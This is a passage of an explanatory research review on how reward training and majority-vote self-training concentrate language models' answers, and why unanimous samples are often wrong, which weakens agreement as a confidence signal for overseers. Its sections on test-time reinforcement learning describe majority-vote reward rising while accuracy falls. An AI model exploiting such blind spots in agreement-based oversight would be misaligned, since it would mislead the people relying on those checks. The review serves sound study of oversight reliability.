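The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Putting the two sums together gives

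−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). It is largest when that divergence is zero, so the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each output's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales.

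With two answers, A and B, the odds of A change by a factor of exp((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the policy starts with a 50% probability on each answer, and the reward is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Penalty weight β | Factor on the odds of A | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% |

A gap of 0.3 might mean only that people like A somewhat better. The final 99.8% depends on the size of the gap and the penalty weight, and doesn't measure how likely A is to be true. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty weight of 0.005 in its own maths training, at which a gap of 0.03 would have the same effect. The comparison is rough because the paper's algorithm also rescales the rewards. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves towards it.

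The adjustments in the calibration theorem have the same form. They multiply the probabilities of some outputs by an exponential factor, then rescale. After pretraining, no such adjustment should improve the model's fit to the data. Reward training then makes adjustments that raise the reward, whether or not they improve the fit, so nothing keeps the model calibrated.

The raters' taste for familiar text could add to the effect. Suppose that, between equally good responses, people slightly prefer the more typical one, so that the reward includes a term α ln π₀(y). The optimum is then proportional to

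π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is now the rest of the reward. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, this raises the original probabilities to the fifth power, much as a temperature of 0.2 would if the software applied it to whole responses.

If a calibrated model chooses between two equally rewarded answers, this change can raise the frequency of its top answer from 60% to 88%, though that answer is still right in only 60% of such cases. A top answer that started at 90% ends above 99.99%. The 90% questions still produce more agreement than the 60% questions, so an overseer with unlimited samples could tell them apart, but this is much harder with ten samples. Before the change, all ten would match on 0.6% of the 60% questions and 35% of the 90% questions. Afterwards, they match on 29% of the 60% questions and practically all of the 90% questions.

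### When the reward is correctness

Training on tasks with an answer key ought to be safer, because it would concentrate the right answers and leave the wrong ones scattered, as an overseer wants. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the probability of right answers by exp(1/β) and keeps the wrong ones in the same proportions to one another. If the policy never gets a question right, every output earns 0 and the optimum is the original distribution.

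In real training, every question shares the same weights, so rewarding answers to some questions can also affect the spread of answers to others. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a correctness reward and measured its entropy on prompts from maths and other fields during training. Entropy fell fastest on maths prompts but also fell on the others, so the model's outputs became more concentrated even on kinds of problem that training had not rewarded.

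Researchers call a steep fall of this sort entropy collapse. Zhang and colleagues quote an empirical relation that Cui and colleagues found in 2025 between a model's performance R and its average token entropy H during such training:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants. On this curve, performance rises as entropy falls, with diminishing returns. Going from H = 1 to H = 0.5 adds 1.07a to performance, going from 0.5 to 0 adds 0.65a, and the most a run can reach is b − a. Zhang and colleagues also give an approximation for the fall itself. Entropy drops when an update strengthens tokens that were already likely. Jin and colleagues trace most of the collapse to tokens in responses that scored above the average of their group, whose probability the training raises.

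A model can get better at maths without losing the spread of its answers. When Jin and colleagues added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level, entropy stayed near that level and accuracy on a hard maths competition still rose, ending higher than without the bonus.

Their experiments also connect entropy collapse with calibration. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap. Overconfidence grew when the researchers pushed entropy down and eased when they pushed it up. Across four settings, the more entropy collapsed, the worse the miscalibration was. Because the researchers changed entropy on purpose, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across existing models would be. However, it comes from a single model and concerns token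 probabilities, which can behave differently from agreement between answers.

### Which entropy matters for agreement

Token entropy averages the model's uncertainty over every token it writes. In a 200-token response, 199 tokens might be certain and one an even choice between two methods that lead to different answers. The average token entropy is then 0.005 bits, which looks like total collapse, but the answer entropy is 1 bit and samples split evenly between the two answers. The three phrasings of "Paris" showed the reverse, with varied wording and the same answer. An overseer therefore can't infer from a fall in token entropy how often samples will agree.

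Answer entropy measures the spread of a model's answers, but a drop in its average over many questions can mean either that the model learned more correct answers or that it concentrated on fewer wrong ones. Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and, on each of the other 50, spreads its samples evenly over four wrong answers. Its average answer entropy is 1 bit. One training run teaches it to always answer 25 more questions correctly and leaves the rest unchanged. Another teaches it no correct answers but narrows the four wrong answers on each question to two, still evenly split. Both runs lower the average to 0.5 bits. With five samples per question, the expected number of questions on which all five samples give the same wrong answer starts at 0.2. The first run lowers it to 0.1, while the second raises it to 3.1.

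Low entropy is fine when the model knows the answer. A model asked for the capital of France should say Paris in every sample. Concentration does damage on questions the model gets wrong, and measuring that requires a set of questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues observe that base models generally have higher token entropy than instruction-tuned models of the same family, which is compatible with either of the two training runs.

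### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that language models repeat themselves comes from questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each. They used an embedding model to convert the responses into vectors, which are close together when texts have similar meanings, and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is at most 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

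Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to that last comparison because any two texts on the same topic will be more similar than a blurb for a new religion and an essay on oxygen. They measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, so a real effect remains, but it is far smaller than the original comparison suggests.

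They also dispute the claim that metaphors about time fall into two clusters, a river and a weaver. In their own sample of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river, 13.6% used the weaver, and the rest used many rarer images. In 2,150 of the original responses, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. These figures correct the description, but a single image in nine out of ten responses is still a strong concentration. A more cautiously worded version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes two visible regions in a two-dimensional plot and calls the unrelated requests a reference for scale, "not a matched baseline".

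If responses with different ideas routinely score 0.7, as the re-analysis suggests, an overseer can't treat a high similarity score as a match between answers, and a system that counts votes by embedding similarity will count agreement where there is none. Neither study shows that post-training caused the repetition. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, listing pretraining data, alignment and several other possibilities. People may also use the river metaphor, which is at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot that paid people online for answers to find out how often they use it, but dropped the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

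## How often are unanimous samples wrong?

Researchers can count how often a model's samples agree on a wrong answer when the right answer is known. Most of these counts concern self-consistency voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. They gave a model a few worked examples with written reasoning, then took the most common answer from 40 responses to each new question. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM answered 56.5% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K correctly with a single response at temperature 0, and 74.4% with voting.

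On the cyclist problem, for example, PaLM at temperature 0 subtracted only the first 20 miles from 60 and answered 40, while the two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25. The most likely single response can be wrong even when the right answer is more likely overall, because the right answer's probability is spread across many different responses.

Voting no longer produces gains of that size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering, on MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems. The models were right about 95% of the time with one sample, and voting over eight samples added only about one percentage point.

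### What the vote needs and what confidence needs

A vote over many samples returns the policy's most likely answer, so it is right whenever the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one. The correct answer doesn't need a majority. If it has a probability of 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each, a single sample is usually wrong, but a large enough vote is almost always right because the errors are scattered. Voting doesn't require samples to be independent given the truth, and samples from one policy generally aren't.

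An overseer who treats the agreement rate as a measure of confidence also needs the model's wrong answers to differ from one another on questions it can't answer reliably. Otherwise, samples agree as strongly on wrong answers as on right ones. The votes must also depend on content, and training must not have produced agreement for its own sake. Wang and colleagues proposed using agreement this way because it correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. That was thin evidence for using it on much harder questions, as others now do.

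### Strong agreement on hard questions

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical exam question, mainly from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. On MedQA, a standard question set, all eight samples agreed on 59% of questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. An overseer without an answer key could not have learned from the votes that unanimous answers were much less reliable on the second set.

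Ding ran a larger audit in a graduate computer science course, where 53 participants drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from three sizes of OpenAI's gpt-4.1, a model family from 2025. Their 265,000 samples covered GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with four options each, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

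Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right. The correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they order the questions identically. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, so agreement was always somewhat informative but never highly informative. Agreement was more informative on AIME than on GPQA, as one would expect if errors scatter more when there are a thousand possible answers instead of four.

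Samples from gpt-4.1, the largest model, agreed most often, but their agreement was the weakest evidence that an answer was correct. At least 80% of its samples gave the same answer on 77% of GPQA entries, where an entry is one participant's 50 samples on one question. Of those majority answers, 48% were wrong, only four percentage points below the model's 52% error rate across all entries. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement on 62% of entries, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong.

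In a separate comparison, gpt-4.1-mini was wrong on 28% of high-agreement entries when participants asked it to reason step by step, and on 39% when they didn't. Either way, 59% of entries had high agreement.

The participants did not record which versions of the models they used, and some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. Both models got 48% right, but gpt-4.1's samples reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and gpt-4.1-mini's on 63%. This confirmed that the larger model agreed with itself more without being right more often, but the sample is too small to confirm that agreement was a worse guide for that model.

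Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once a consensus formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. This works because early agreement predicts the result of the full vote, even when that result is wrong.

### Moving the options around

Ding tested how much of the agreement came from an option's position by presenting 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. Each letter was correct on twelve of the questions. The majority chose the same answer, whatever its letter, in all three orders on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Since gpt-4.1 reaches 80% agreement on about four in five GPQA questions, some of its strong majorities must have switched to a different answer when the options were reordered.

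Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options lowered accuracy from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1, though the margins of error overlap. Avoiding D can't easily explain these drops, because D was correct on a quarter of the questions in the original order too, so chance may have played a part. The instability of the majority answers is better evidence that some of the agreement came from the positions of the options.

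### When voting makes answers worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question from each of two small 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting over those samples was less accurate than taking a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

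Majority voting can lower accuracy on more questions than it improves and still raise average accuracy, because the gains can be larger than the losses. If the right answer to a question has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 50%, a large vote is almost never right, so voting lowers accuracy by about 30 points. If the right answer has 40% and each wrong answer has 20%, a large vote is almost always right, so voting raises accuracy by about 60 points. Losses cannot go much beyond 50 points, because a right answer with more than half the probability would win the vote. With four options, gains can approach 75 points. Bahuguna's largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

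The finding that voting lowers accuracy on most questions therefore mostly reflects how hard the test was for these models. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, and a wrong vote removes the occasional right answer that a single sample would have given.

For an overseer, it matters more whether the level of agreement could show which majority answers were wrong. These are the shares of majority answers that were right at each level.

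| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama's majority answers were no more likely to be right when its samples agreed strongly than when they agreed weakly. Althoubi's simple model of guessing helps explain why. It assumes that an AI model knows the answers to a fraction k of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Llama's accuracy of 31.3% then implies that it knew about 8% of the answers and guessed nearly three-quarters of the ones it got right. No measure of the model's confidence can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Qwen is the fairer test, and its strong majorities were right more often than its weak ones, but still only about half the time.

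Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepts the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% of them agree and otherwise takes the majority answer from 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always using 64. The rule returns a majority answer in both cases, so it had little chance of doing better, and its failure to do so is weaker evidence against relying on agreement than the table is.

Token probabilities didn't identify the bad votes either. The average entropy of a response mostly measured how predictable its prose was, because the answer was one token among about 600. Bahuguna then looked at the probability of the answer letter alone. Samples that disagreed with the majority typically favoured their own letter over the next most likely one by odds of more than 700 million to one. The model's reasoning had apparently determined the answer before it wrote the letter, so these odds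 could not show which of several disagreeing samples to trust.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives at temperature 0 and repeats in every random sample. They drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and grouped them by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues did. They tested nine 2024 models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

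Unanimous answers can become more reliable as models grow, even as a larger share of the remaining errors becomes unanimous. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions and is unanimously right on 40, unanimously wrong on 10, and inconsistently wrong on 30. A larger model is unanimously right on 75, unanimously wrong on 10, and inconsistently wrong on 5. The error rate among unanimous answers falls from 20% to 12%, but an overseer who relies on disagreement to find errors misses two-thirds of the larger model's errors, compared with a quarter of the smaller one's.

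Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting the errors. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy, the measure from that earlier work, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The drop follows largely from the definition, because entropy should be at its minimum when every sample agrees, so a right answer can't score lower than the error.

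Methods that don't count votes also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.69 to 0.86, so the activations held some information about these errors that repeated sampling could not reveal.

A model that strongly prefers one wrong answer can produce such errors even if its samples are independent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026) tested this on Ding's data. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some of the runs, simulated independent samples with those preferences, and compared agreement among the simulated wrong votes with agreement among the wrong votes in the remaining runs. For gpt-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.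 Most of the shortfall may come from the course participants' different prompts, since letting preferences vary between runs raised the simulated agreement above the observed level. They also sampled five newer open-weight models under fixed conditions, and there stable preferences reproduced practically all of the agreement. The result doesn't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

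### Switching reasoning on

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training data, post-training and size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on errors. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a 2025 model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning from the same weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks, at temperature 0.6, from the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions with reasoning on and off.

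Althoubi measured how concentrated the errors were with a collision index, the probability that two different wrong samples, chosen at random, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose all eight samples are wrong, with six giving the same answer and the other two each giving a different one. The index is (6 × 5 + 0 + 0)/(8 × 7), or 30/56, about 0.54. It would be 1 if all eight gave the same wrong answer and 0 if they gave eight different ones. The study averages the index over problems with at least two wrong samples.

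The table gives the index for each benchmark and model size, along with the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
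| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when the model used reasoning. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would show an increase about once in a thousand times. But the comparisons come from only two sets of weights, so they are not fully independent, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance.

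The model also gets fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, and the ones it still gets wrong may have an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems. The other nine all showed a difference in the same direction, nearly as large as before.

The experiment isolates the effect of producing a long chain of reasoning. Both modes use the same post-trained weights, so it can't show whether post-training concentrated the model's errors. The comparison is between more and less reasoning, since the 8B model still wrote about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem with the long chain switched off, compared with about 5,300 with it on.

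### Why voting hardly suffered

Voting should work less well when wrong samples tend to agree with each other. If three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins when the five wrong ones split two, two and one, but loses when all five agree. Across the eight models in Althoubi's study, when only a minority of samples were right, the right answer still won 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference could be due to chance.

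Reasoning also left far fewer problems on which this could matter. When most samples are right, the vote is almost always right, however the errors are distributed. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples corrected about a quarter of the errors a single sample would have made, in both the reasoning models and the others.

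Turning reasoning on nevertheless made agreement a somewhat poorer guide to whether an answer was right. For the 8B model, agreement's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks together. The 32B model showed the same pattern, though comparisons between different models did not. Even the lower figures are well above chance. Voting almost never overturned an answer that most samples had right.

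Taking more samples rarely corrects a wrong majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) took votes over 16 samples from three open reasoning models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on 150 competition maths problems. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have failed in most of these cases. Eight further samples from the same model rarely agreed on a different answer, but when the first vote was wrong, usually no answer got five of the eight votes. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning on these problems, which had no multiple-choice options for errors to concentrate on.

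### Models closer to the frontier

Most of these experiments used small or ageing models. Ding added an exploratory check on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Opus was more consistent than Sonnet but not more accurate, the same pattern gpt-4.1 had shown in its own family. However, the check covered only 48 questions, and Ding could not control the temperature.

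*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam questions and calculations. It changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering its options or translating it, rather than resampling identical prompts, and measured whether the answer stayed the same. Sixty percent of all errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

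That 60% is the share of errors that were consistent, but an overseer who sees a consistent answer needs to know the share of consistent answers that were errors. By the paper's counts, that share was 1,213 out of 20,792, or 5.8%, compared with 33.7% for inconsistent answers. Consistency was a good sign, but most errors could still be consistent because both models answered most questions correctly and consistently.

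The next table compares each model's error rate among high-agreement answers with its overall error rate. High agreement means at least 80%, or at least 75% in Bahuguna's rows.

| Source | Model and questions | Wrong overall | Wrong at high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahuguna | Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 69% | 71% |
| Bahuguna | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 63% | 47% |
| Ding | gpt-4.1, GPQA | 52% | 48% |
| Ding | gpt-4.1-mini, GPQA | 48% | 36% |
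| Ding | Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | 42% | 36% |
| Ding | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | 37% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 9% | 6% |

The error rate at high agreement depends heavily on how hard the questions are for the model, so an overseer can't assume that the figure in one row applies to another. A low error rate may be due more to easy questions than to agreement. Selecting high-agreement answers cut the error rate by nearly half for Sonnet, by about a third in the finance tests, and by less than a tenth for gpt-4.1.

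Other recent results on strong models are more limited. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three extra samples all repeated a trivia error in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for Claude Sonnet. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, paired each question with two different sets of documents. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to answer wrongly with the second set if it had done so with the first, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. The paper attributes most errors to stable false beliefs, but the same ratios could arise if some tasks were harder than others and the agents failed them in a different way each time.

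None of these studies tested the strongest models released in late 2026, so the error rate among those models' unanimous answers is still unknown. In the finance tests, when Zhang and colleagues raised the required consistency from 0.5 to 1, the share of all answers that were both consistent and wrong fell only from 7.2% to 5.05%.

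## What happens when the majority answer becomes the training label?

*TTRL*, by Zuo and colleagues, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses a model's majority answer as a pseudo-label and rewards the samples that match it. This training helps produce the agreement that an overseer would later count as evidence, so it breaks the assumption that nothing has selected for agreement.

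### The training loop

The training runs for many rounds. When a question comes up again, its label comes from a new vote among the updated model's answers, so each round's training affects the next round's label.

Training on majority answers can improve accuracy substantially. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on each test's questions without the answers, then scored it on the same test. Its single-sample accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond. Single samples from the trained model were also more accurate than a 64-sample vote by the original model, so training did more than teach the model to reproduce its original majority answers.

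### What one update does to the odds

He and colleagues work out the effect on a single question. They use the same formula as for learning from preferences, in which the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Here the reward r is 1 for responses that give the majority answer and 0 for the rest, and the starting policy is the one that held the vote. If the majority answer has probability p before the update, the best policy gives it probability

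p′ = p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p].

Dividing by the probability of all the other answers gives

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. An answer that starts at 40% goes to 64% after one update, then to 83%, 93% and 97%. Agreement more than doubles in four updates, whether or not the answer is right.

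The updates also shrink the difference in agreement between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, which is what made agreement informative. Suppose the top answer starts with a 60% share of samples on questions where it is right and 40% on questions where it is wrong. Five samples are then 7.6 times as likely to all give the top answer when it is right as when it is wrong. After four updates with β = 1, the shares are 98.8% and 97.3%, and the ratio falls to 1.08. An overseer who saved samples from before the training would still have the stronger evidence.

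### Convergence to the first majority

Real training takes one gradient step per round, which covers only part of the distance to that round's best policy. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the same answer wins the vote in every round and every update makes progress. Their theorem defines progress as a rise in that probability each round, which isn't enough, because the probability could keep rising without ever passing 60%. The proof in their appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance.

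Once the share is close to 1, the remaining gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. With full updates the factor is e^(−1/β), or 0.37 when β = 1. With partial updates the gap shrinks more slowly. The limiting policy always gives the first round's majority answer, but it keeps the original proportions among the responses that lead to that answer. Its samples could therefore still differ in wording and reasoning even though their answers are identical.

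He and colleagues tested this on four maths problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 samples per round. For each problem, the answer that was most common at the start grew from between 7% and 15% of the samples to at least 98.5% after 50 rounds.

### Rise, then fall

Training on majority answers to a large set of problems can help for a while before it does harm. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority labels and once with the correct answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained with majority labels at first matched or beat the one trained with correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward for matching the majority kept rising.

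The researchers varied the temperature, batch size, penalty weight and number of samples, and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly every setting eventually degraded. The most stable setting they found collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

An overseer without an answer key would find it hard to know when to stop training, because the majority reward rises during both the improvement and the decline. He et al. suggest using the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more. They describe this as a test that needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those the correct answers would give, which an overseer can't calculate without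 a key.

They also trained the same model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward based on confidence instead of votes. Training changed the correctness of the temperature-0 answer on only three problems, fixing two answers and making one wrong. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong.

In a run reported in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 2025 AIME while almost all its majority-vote labels were wrong. Its average agreement rate climbed to nearly 100%, while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The rise in agreement is the more informative result, since the model had little accuracy to lose. On the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, training with majority-vote labels cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. A model four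 to five times its size improved on those questions, from 72.4% to 76.1%.

### How a question settles on one answer

The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes, but when two answers start with similar probabilities, chance can decide which one wins the vote. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the second wins 38% of nine-sample votes. When it does, training rewards it, which narrows or reverses the gap and makes it more likely to win again.

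In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) derive the probability of each outcome. In the simplest case, where training on one answer has no side effects on the others, the runner-up wins if the cumulative effect of chance in the early votes outweighs its starting deficit. This effect is approximately normally distributed, so the runner-up could plausibly win when the deficit is small but has almost no chance when it is large. In a simulated question with ten options, two of them close, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Most of these contests were decided long before either answer became dominant.

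Answers in a neural network share parameters, so when training makes the trailing answers less likely, it also lowers the probability of whichever leading answer shares more parameters with them. An answer that starts slightly ahead can therefore still be likely to lose, for a reason unrelated to the question.

Hwang and colleagues tested their account on MMLU-Pro questions with three language models. Before training, they predicted the final answers from the starting probabilities and measurements of how the answers were linked, without using the correct answers. These predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model that they fitted to the outcomes afterwards. The researchers counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95% probability. In the sets that they trained for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions, so more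 training would not have corrected the wrong winners.

### When many questions collapse together

Different questions also share parameters, so training can push all their answers towards the same option. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models this mathematically. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions with two options, and it slightly favours A on half of them and B on the rest. Some of its parameters affect only one question, while others raise the probability of A on every question. At first, rewards for A and rewards for B push the shared parameters in opposite directions and cancel out. But if A happens to win slightly more votes, the shared parameters move towards A. This makes A the majority answer on some questions that were closely split, and training on those answers moves the shared parameters further towards A.

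Meanwhile, training strengthens the model's separate preference on each question, and a firm preference resists the common drift. The result depends on which process is faster. With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model's preference on it takes longer to become firm. The drift doesn't slow down, because the shared parameters collect a signal from all the questions. Above a critical number of questions, the drift is fast enough that the model ends up answering A to everything. Its samples then agree perfectly, and its accuracy equals the share of questions for which A is correct. Training has created the same kind of fixed habit as in the model that always answers "B".

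The critical number is lower when questions are more strongly linked and when the model is initially less sure of its answers. In a small Transformer (the kind of neural network used for language models), removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this network. The theory was less successful at forecasting individual runs. Its predictions from the initial network ranked runs by risk, but were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. Ding also tried a bonus for spreading answers evenly across the options. It stopped the drift to a single option, but the questions then collapsed together in another way and accuracy still suffered.

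### When the majority is a good enough teacher

Majority labels work best when most first-round majority answers are right, because training then makes the model reliably give correct answers that it used to give only sometimes. Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

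Some of that gain may come from the model learning to format its answers properly and finish its responses. Before training, it scored lower on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty (25.9% against 36.3%), and its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, those responses averaged 624 tokens. Poor formatting and unfinished responses would explain both the low score and the long responses. Training on the majority answer can correct these faults because responses without a usable answer rarely win the vote.

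Zuo and colleagues give another reason why training can succeed even when many labels are wrong. On the 2024 AIME, only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

This figure makes the labels look better than they are. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples on average. If a pseudo-label is wrong, the only misjudged responses are those that match it and those that give the correct answer, and the second group can't be larger than the first. At that average, about two-thirds or more of the rewards would be right even if every pseudo-label were wrong. But every reward of 1 would go to a wrong answer, and under the update formula that answer's odds would grow by the same factor as if it were correct.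 The answers also stop being scattered as training proceeds.

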